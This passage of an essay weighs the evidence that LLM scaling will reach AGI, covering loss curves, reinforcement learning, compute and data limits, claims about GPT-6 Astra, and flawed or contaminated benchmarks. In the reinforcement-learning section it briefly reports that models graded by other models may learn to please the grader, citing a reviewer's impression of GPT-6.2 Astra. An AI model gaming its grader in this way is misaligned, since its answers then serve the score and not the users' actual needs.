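Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with difficult thinking. A model can lower its loss by getting better at spelling, grammar, common facts or programming conventions. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on hard reasoning. If a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%, it has become much better at hard reasoning, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. That is less than a hundredth of the improvement from ten times the compute, and too small for someone watching the loss to notice.

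Abilities may also seem to appear suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish without an error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Todd uses a similar example to explain why AI often goes from useless to useful at a task quite quickly.

Lower loss has nevertheless brought broader ability so far. Todd notes that scores on BIG-Bench Hard rose steadily as training compute grew a thousandfold. Researchers chose the benchmark's varied questions because language models did badly on them. Models also learned things from text that experts had thought couldn't be learned that way. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never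 learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently what would happen to the object.

OpenAI has since published some of its own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper gives the loss (which Pachocki calls log-perplexity) of successive models on internal OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step, scored about 0.91. A later model, which began solving open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

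Pachocki takes this as evidence that loss is a good general measure of a model's intelligence, but he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. If the company with the best data can't predict its next model's abilities from its loss, nobody can say what loss would correspond to AGI, or whether any would.

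The match between scores and abilities is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI chose the milestones after seeing what the models could do, and almost any two things that improve over several years will correlate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks how much of the correlation comes from this. He points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it was far more capable and came out almost three years later. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape results from how the scores were measured. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, which would affect comparisons between older and newer models.

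A better test would use models from different companies. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models use the same tokens. If models with equal losses have similar abilities after similar further training, Pachocki's claim will be more convincing. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's head of AI acknowledged that most companies' scores aren't comparable in this way.

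### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

GPT-5.2 improved so much on GPT-4 because developers had found other ways to use compute. One was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Todd says this didn't seem to work before 2023, because the models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer, so there was little to reinforce. Once the models became reliable enough, it worked very well. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4o to create o1, which scored 70%.

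The other way was to let a model write much longer chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it spent up to 100 times longer on them, with roughly the same gain each time the thinking time doubled. OpenAI says its models have since produced more than 100 billion tokens in solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute, the rate 80,000 Hours uses for human thought, would need more than 600 years without a break to produce that many.

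Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains would soon become too expensive. From OpenAI's published graphs for o1, he estimated that reinforcement learning had to increase about 10,000-fold to match the improvement from 100 times as much thinking. He also estimated that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs, because they had started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning accounts for half of those costs, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000.

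When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of training compute, a developer can do ten times as much of it and raise total training compute by only 9%. When it takes up half, doing ten times as much requires 5.5 times the total. According to 80,000 Hours, it now takes up more than half. From here it can therefore grow only about as fast as total training compute, so the very rapid improvement that followed o1 was partly a one-time gain.

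A company pays to train a model once and spreads that cost over all its users, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. If a hundred times more thinking raises the price of an answer from 10 cents to $10, that is a trivial price for a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades, but far too much for sorting an office's email.

Work by Epoch AI partly answers Ord. In 2023, its researchers estimated that letting a model compute for longer when answering could sometimes improve results as much as using a hundred times more compute in training. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, so an answer that costs $10 now may soon cost a few cents. Developers can also use the expensive answers to train the next model, which then learns to reach similar answers with much less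 computation.

Progress since Ord's article has also been faster than a reader of it might have expected. In August 2025 Todd, who is not a pessimist about AI progress, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in its hardest tier. This suggests that o1's graphs were a poor guide to what reinforcement learning could achieve in mathematics. It doesn't refute Ord's point about cost, because a company that has already spent heavily on reinforcement learning still has to multiply that larger amount to make further gains.

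Success in mathematics also doesn't show that the method works equally well elsewhere. A program can check a proof in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. Todd replies that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so one model can grade another's work. But the model being graded may learn to produce answers that score well rather than answers that are good. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. These are one reviewer's impressions, but they are what we would expect if reinforcement learning improved checkable skills much faster than judgement.

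### How long the inputs can keep growing

Training compute for the largest models has more than quadrupled each year since about 2011, according to Todd. At that rate, it increases tenfold about every 20 months, bringing the 34% cut in remaining loss each time. He thinks this growth can continue until at least 2028. By then a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-4, for about $6 billion to $10 billion.

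Growth in the compute used for pretraining has already faltered once. Each GPT model had used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the one before, so GPT-5 should have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, but it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two explanations that are less dramatic than some people's conclusion that scaling was dead. Reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model, and OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of that size would have occupied around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

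Later results favour these explanations. OpenAI's losses began falling again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. A pause caused by a shortage of chips or a better use for them is weak evidence that larger models have stopped improving, but good evidence that companies can't keep increasing compute a hundredfold every two years, or tenfold each year.

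A lack of money is unlikely to stop this growth before 2028. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year as of late 2026, ten times the cost of the training run just described. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Companies could afford it only if their revenue kept multiplying as it has since 2022, which depends on AI becoming useful enough to replace a large amount of human work. The forecast that scaling will continue into the 2030s therefore partly assumes the progress in AI that it is meant to support.

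**Chips** may be the tightest limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used its most advanced factories mostly for mobile phone chips, so AI companies could get more chips by taking a larger share of its output, and they now have about half. Once they have most of it, TSMC will have to build more factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML's output might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year. Each tenfold increase would then take developers more than five years instead of 20 months.

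Electricity is easier to buy than a lithography machine, but power stations take a long time to build. At the current rate of chip sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. Companies could afford to pay two or three times the normal price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model, but they might still have to wait for permits and skilled workers.

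**Data** was the most plausible obstacle when Todd wrote the first version of his article. The Chinchilla rule shows why. With 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations. A budget of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore calls for a model with about 13 trillion parameters and

$$D = 20\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10^{28}}{120}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens},$$

or 260 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all the public text people have written comes to about 300 trillion. And developers often use more than 20 tokens per parameter, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run.

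So pretraining on human text alone can't grow much beyond that point. Todd answers that models can now write their own training data. A developer can ask a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. This largely solves the problem for mathematics and code. It is much less clear where more data would come from for skills that a program can't check.

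Better methods can make up for some of these limits. Todd estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, or about threefold each year. If the amount of compute used also grows fourfold each year, the combined effect is a twelvefold yearly increase in what he calls "effective" compute. At that rate, the best model of 2028 would have about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase that separated GPT-4 from GPT-2.

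Chinchilla was an example of such a gain. According to the corrected formula, a developer who balanced model size and data properly could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. But a developer can correct that imbalance only once. Further gains require new ideas, and Todd accepts that each is harder to find than the last and that steady progress therefore requires more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and no company can keep growing at that rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow them down.

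Todd concludes that by about 2028 to 2032, either AI will have become good enough to do much of AI research or progress will slow considerably. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. Unlike a proof, which a model can check by reasoning, a new training method has to be tested by training models, which takes chips and time. Ord, by contrast, told Wiblin in an interview that AI's contribution to its own development probably won't set off an explosion of progress, though he considers one credible, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

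Growth in compute until about 2028 is one of the safer predictions in this subject, because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started building the data centres. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also count compute trends and scaling laws among the few inputs to AGI forecasts with real predictive value, but they call the forecasting methods immature.

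### Whether another discovery is needed

Sutton, whose essay inspired many believers in scaling, doubts that LLMs are the kind of method he argued for. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs rely on human knowledge in the form of text, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did as much as anyone to make scaling its strategy, has also changed his emphasis. He told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research had begun. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He still thought a system that could learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

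LeCun has long argued that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence and that machines will need to learn how the physical world works, from video for example, so that they can predict the results of their actions. His failed prediction about the object on the table should reduce confidence in his judgement of what models can learn from text, but it doesn't settle whether they can learn everything that way. Despite his doubts about LLMs, he said in 2025 that human-level AI might be only several years away.

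Sutskever and LeCun both reject the claim that more computing power and data will lead to general intelligence, but they allow that human-level AI may arrive soon. People who quote them as evidence that AGI is far off misrepresent their views.

The best-known survey on the question has the same limitation. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report with a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

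This is evidence that many people who know the field doubted that scaling would be enough, but it has three weaknesses. First, the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent AI researchers in general, and few worked at the companies that train the largest models. Second, they answered before most of the progress in reasoning models, including all of the progress in 2026. Third, "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. In early 2025, one respondent might have counted reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a current approach while another considered it new, so the two could have given different answers while expecting the same future.

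Todd forecasts that researchers will keep making discoveries, rather than claiming that developers can simply enlarge today's models. He therefore rejects the fourth premise, at least in its pure form. He observes that every year or two, when one source of progress seemed about to run out, researchers found another, as they did with reasoning in 2024. He expects at least one more by 2030, perhaps a way for models to learn from small amounts of data or to keep updating their parameters while in use.

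That forecast is reasonable, since more researchers, with more funding, are looking for such discoveries than before. But it rests on a handful of past cases, and people remember successful ideas better than failed ones. It also gives little indication of whether the next discovery will be the one that AGI requires. For example, a method that makes models twice as good at mathematics would count as a new source of progress but might not help them learn an office job.

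It could also make the method claim impossible to refute. If a model that updates its own parameters while in use turns out to be AGI, believers in scaling could call it a refinement of the LLM, and sceptics could call it the breakthrough they had said was needed. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new method. They could reasonably count more parameters, more data, more reinforcement learning and longer thinking as scaling, but not a model's ability to keep learning after release.

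By that standard, Todd also gives the best reason to doubt that scaling will be enough. He notes that most professional jobs consist largely of long, badly defined tasks that require a lot of background knowledge. These tasks are rarely in the training data, and nobody can check the results quickly, so neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning teaches them well. If models remain bad at them, even models that are superhuman at math and programming will be tools that people have to direct. But Todd says models are improving at these tasks too, from a lower starting point.

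## What test scores show about general intelligence

Most of the evidence that LLMs are improving comes from benchmarks. An argument from benchmark scores to AGI has two steps. The first is that a model that does well on tests of many different abilities has those abilities, and the second is that a machine with so many abilities is generally intelligent. The first step raises a factual question about whether each test measures the ability it is named after, while the second depends partly on what people mean by "general intelligence".

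### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and two other academics think the argument succeeds. Their comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They drop every requirement that individual people don't meet, so an AGI needn't know everything, even in one field, or be able to do every task. An AGI also needn't work like a brain or surpass people.

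Having set those demands aside, Chen and colleagues judge LLMs by their behavior, as people judge one another. We accept that a chemist understands chemistry without looking inside her head. Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, which is roughly what the Turing test measures. In an experiment from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. The second level is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have reached the lower two levels, and that we call people intelligent on much weaker evidence.

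This is a good answer to anyone who says that a chatbot can't be intelligent because it makes mistakes. Their answer to the complaint that LLMs need far more examples than children do is less convincing. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but learning an unfamiliar game is also a cognitive task, and how long it takes matters to someone who needs a player soon.

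The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noticed that the definition shifts during the argument. When critics object that LLMs can't control a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement biased towards humans, although their own definition of AGI was a list of what humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a ten-year-old is generally intelligent by almost anyone's standard, but a machine that matched a ten-year-old wouldn't match human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Chen and colleagues make a fair case that LLMs have some general intelligence, with a stranger mix of strengths than any child's, but not yet that AGI exists.

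### Where the critics disagree about words and where about facts

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that the claim depends on Chen and colleagues redefining it as success on tests. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula has no pass mark and so can't show that today's models fall short of AGI. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who do set a pass mark, and GPT-5 scored far below it.

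Their factual claim is that models do well under test conditions and get worse when the real situation differs only a little. In medical studies they cite, models still answered accurately when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes. If a model can answer a question about a scan without the scan, the question doesn't measure whether it can read scans. This is their best evidence, and Chen and colleagues could accept it without changing their own definition. It comes from 2025, so someone would have to repeat the studies on newer models to see if they have the same weakness.

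They also cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence because it is a forecast, and because firms can take years to adopt a machine that is already capable.

The deepest disagreement is about whether it matters how an answer is produced. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, yet nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, LLMs and human evaluators judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently.

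That experiment shows a difference in behaviour as well as in process. A test that gave credit for saying "I can't tell" would have detected the difference in behaviour. Chen and colleagues could therefore say that a better test would fix the problem, and to that extent the dispute is about facts.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass every typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table couldn't exist, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 words and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but replies that his point is about what "intelligent" means. He is right that the word doesn't just mean giving good answers. Still, most people use "AGI" to describe what a machine can do, and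 any machine small enough to exist would have to produce most of its answers without looking them up.

### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

Seven months after the *Nature* article, two executives made a similar claim with much less argument. Greg Brockman told reporters on 3 September 2026 that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left the reader to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

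Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he told reporters that the ability to operate a computer could count as the start of the "AGI era" (Fortune, 2026). OSWorld 2.0 tests that ability. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. These are real improvements, but a score of 72.6% does not in itself mark the point where AGI begins.

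Three days later, Jensen Huang announced on X that AGI had arrived. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that his post gave the number of Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra but did not define AGI. It adds that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

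Neither man named a test that Astra had passed and earlier models had failed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that they didn't define AGI either, but The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Checking whether a model meets that definition would still require a test. The two statements therefore add almost nothing to the evidence from Astra's scores.

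### Two tests that were supposed to last

Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best score at the time was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

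In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, missing one problem. It then solved that problem too, the last one no AI had solved. After 14 months, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, which means scores are now too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish a good model from a better one.

The scores of 5% and 97.6% come from different versions of the test, but errors in the original version can't explain the gap. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and every fault made the program reject a right answer, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%. Leaked answers are a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions. But Epoch AI withheld some from the company, and a model that missed only one problem must have solved nearly all of those too. The improvement in mathematics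 is therefore real and very large.

Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and the company Scale AI collected its questions from academics in dozens of fields, keeping only those that the leading models of the time got wrong. They released 3,000 questions in January 2025 and cut them to 2,500 that April. The best models scored below 10% at first. AGI Society gives Astra's score as 57.2% with tools. The early scores were without tools, so part of the rise may come from letting the model look things up or run programs.

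A score of 57.2% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows exactly how much. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it had checked. If an official answer is wrong, a correct response is marked as a mistake. The test kept questions that models got wrong, which probably made this problem worse, because a question with a wrong official answer would pass that filter even if the models answered it correctly.

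Both tests consist of closed questions with short, checkable answers. "Humanity's Last Exam" correctly states that even a high score would not by itself suggest AGI.

### Why an exam for people may not suit a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or trait it is supposed to measure, as a spelling test measures spelling. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether a few hours of puzzles and vocabulary questions can measure a person's general intelligence. The best evidence that they can is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this pattern by a general factor, *g*, which a varied set of tests can estimate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work.

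But the pattern was found in people and may not hold for machines. Nearly every candidate for the bar will remember tomorrow what a client told her today, so examiners can learn a lot from the bar exam without testing for that. When an LLM passes the same exam, they can't assume it has the abilities they didn't test. A person with GPT-5's profile, excellent at mathematics but unable to store new memories, would be a rare neurological case.

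*Pathways to AGI* (2026) sensibly concludes from this that matching people in one domain, such as coding, is direct evidence only of specialised competence under well-defined conditions. It describes benchmarks as probably necessary but insufficient evidence of AGI. More tests help only if they cover different abilities, such as learning a job over a month.

### Learning the answers and learning the test

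A test that starts out valid can also lose its validity, most simply through contamination. LLMs train on much of the public internet, where benchmark questions end up, often with their answers. Landgrebe and Smith describe a check in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked a model to supply it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. But Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination that was reliable in all circumstances.

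Developers can also improve a score without any leak, by training a model on similar questions or choosing the version that scores best. A student who works through twenty past papers learns some real mathematics, but his mark probably overstates how well he'd do on other kinds of problems. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

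This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It applies especially to AI companies, which announce each new model with a table of scores.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug, changes the code, and passes if the project's own tests then succeed. Companies reported their scores for nearly every major model. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting them.

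Its staff had audited 138 of the tasks, or 27.6% of the set, choosing ones that a strong model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, including tests that rejected working solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

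It would be a mistake to conclude that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Faulty tasks are the ones models would be expected to fail, so a sample of failures should contain an unusually large number of them. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks it didn't examine. If all 82 reject correct solutions, an excellent programmer who had never seen the tests would score at most

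$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} \approx 84\%.$$

The top models were scoring near 80%, close to the ceiling of about 84%. At that level, a model may gain more from remembering what the tests require than from programming better, and a score well above 84% would be suspicious.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private company code, which is much less likely to be in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They say contamination explains only part of the difference, since the new tasks were also longer and harder. Nobody can say how much contamination contributed without a test that varies either contamination or task difficulty while holding the other fixed.

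### What remains of the evidence after a test fails

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can repair unfamiliar software. On a sound test, a model with this ability has a 90% chance of a high score and a model without it has a 10% chance. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability to 90%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the answers leaked, and that a leak would give a model without the ability a 90% chance as well. Its overall chance of a high score is

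$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 0.5,$$

so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8 and the probability rises only to 64%. If a leak is certain, the ratio is 1 and the score is worthless. She should then go back to 50%. She has no reason to go below it, because a model that has the ability would have scored well too.

Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible, but they write that the benchmark audits only weaken the case for general intelligence and do not supply a case against it. They also write that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. Some tests reject working code, so some recorded failures may be tasks the model solved.

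A model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have memorised a leaked answer, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs have solved open problems in mathematics. They object that this still isn't general intelligence, and they are right about any single achievement, however spectacular. AGI Society cautions about counting such achievements together, since OpenAI attributed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a different and more capable model than Astra. So a case for AGI has to show that one system has all the abilities.

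### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Even an accurate record of progress may not show that AGI is getting closer. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Hubert Dreyfus took up the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's complaint that AI researchers in the 1960s would get a program to do something simple and assume that further steps of the same kind would lead to human-level intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

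FrontierMath scores could rise to 100% without any progress on the main obstacle to AGI, whatever that is. Similarly, a monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, and a chart of its altitude would look encouraging, but getting better at climbing doesn't help it breathe in space or carry enough fuel to get there.

Dreyfus went too far, though, when he said there was no reason to think that AI was making progress towards its goal. The early steps of present methods had to succeed if those methods lead to AGI, but might have failed otherwise. Suppose someone puts the chance of early success at 100% if the methods lead to AGI and 80% if they don't. Early success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which would raise their probability that the methods lead to AGI from, say, 20% to about 24%. That is weak evidence, and anyone who treats it as strong commits the fallacy.

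Progress is much stronger evidence for near-term human-level AI when it removes an obstacle that informed sceptics had named beforehand. LLMs removed one by learning to handle ordinary language, which Dreyfus had expected to defeat computers because nobody can write down the common sense behind it. This is better evidence than another ten points on a test that already suited machines, though it doesn't prove that no other obstacles remain. It would be weaker evidence if engineers had used a special trick that helped with nothing else.

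By this standard, the fallacy only partly applies to the rise in mathematics scores. Many people expected research-level problems to need a kind of insight that LLMs lacked, and the same general models that solved them also write code and operate computers. But the sceptics' main objections in 2026 are that LLMs can't keep learning after training and become unreliable when circumstances change. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam barely test for either weakness, since a model answers each question and moves on. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, comes closer to testing for them because a player has to work out the rules during the test.

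## Whether AI systems can learn and discover new things

The objection that models can't keep learning is part of a larger argument, which Yarrow Bouchard (2025) makes in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its premises are roughly these:

1. General intelligence requires learning quickly, from little experience, when a situation is new.
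2. Present AI systems learn very slowly during training and then stop.
3. More data and computing power won't repair this.

Bouchard concludes that scaling up current AI systems won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000.

The first premise is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and it fits the way people talk about skill. When we say that a professional can play a game, we expect her to adapt to a strategy nobody has tried before, even if she loses to it five times first. The other two premises are about machines, and events in 2026 cast doubt on both.

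### Sixty thousand years of StarCraft

Bouchard's main evidence that machines learn slowly is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years and reached Grandmaster level, the top league. Bouchard compares it with an imagined person who turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth, or about 23 years of practice. By this count, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

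The imaginary player is deliberately and unrealistically slow. A more realistic player who practised eight hours a day from the age of ten and turned professional at twenty would have practised for a little over three years in total, and the ratio would be about 18,000.

Even so, one program can't establish a claim about all AI systems. AlphaStar learned only StarCraft, whereas its human opponents had spent years learning about space, tools and other people before they first played. Like those players, an LLM has already learned a great deal when it starts a new game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points to a video of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, and the training data probably covered the original, but many human players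 also know about the original before they start.

The amount of text a model reads is better evidence that training is slow. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of twenty. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reads about 7.5 trillion words, some 34,000 times as many. The model also learns more than any person does, including dozens of languages, so the ratio exaggerates the difference, but only an enormous correction would make the two equal.

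Training is therefore slow, as Bouchard says, but a trained model may still pick up something new quickly. An employer who wants the model to learn a job cares about how fast it learns after training.

### Learning in a conversation and learning for good

Each training example changes a model's parameters only slightly, so a model usually needs to see a fact or a skill many times to learn it, but what it learns lasts. In-context learning does not change the parameters. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, perhaps only once, the model can play by them for the rest of the conversation, but it does not retain them afterward.

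A conversation also has a maximum length. Suppose a new employee listens and reads at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day. In 20 working days she takes in 1.4 million words, or about 1.9 million tokens. That is eleven times the 175,000-token limit OpenAI set in its ARC-AGI-3 experiments. Some systems handle this limit by compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. A good summary keeps the details that will matter later, but nobody knows exactly which details those are on the third day of a job.

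Developers can also let a model change its parameters while it is in use. In test-time training, a program adjusts the parameters on the few worked examples that come with a puzzle before answering. The technique reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in a 2024 contest, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A year later, a team from Nvidia won the contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using test-time training on a model of only 4 billion parameters. So companies usually run neural networks without further learning, but they don't have to.

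Continual learning would mean doing this for months, across many tasks, without losing what the model already knew. This is much harder. The same parameters store many different things, so training on new material tends to damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The system would also have to select which experiences to keep. A company would have to prevent the model from revealing one customer's confidential information to another, and check the safety of a model that changed every day.

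In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists six open problems, including continual learning and data efficiency, and says LLMs have made no progress on any of them. The criticism is still reasonable for continual learning, since in October 2026 Todd was still describing models that update their own parameters in use as a discovery that might come by 2030. Whether it holds for data efficiency depends on whether in-context learning counts as learning. It seems it should, since a man with amnesia who picks up a card game in one evening has learned it, even if he has to start again the next day.

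### Games without instructions

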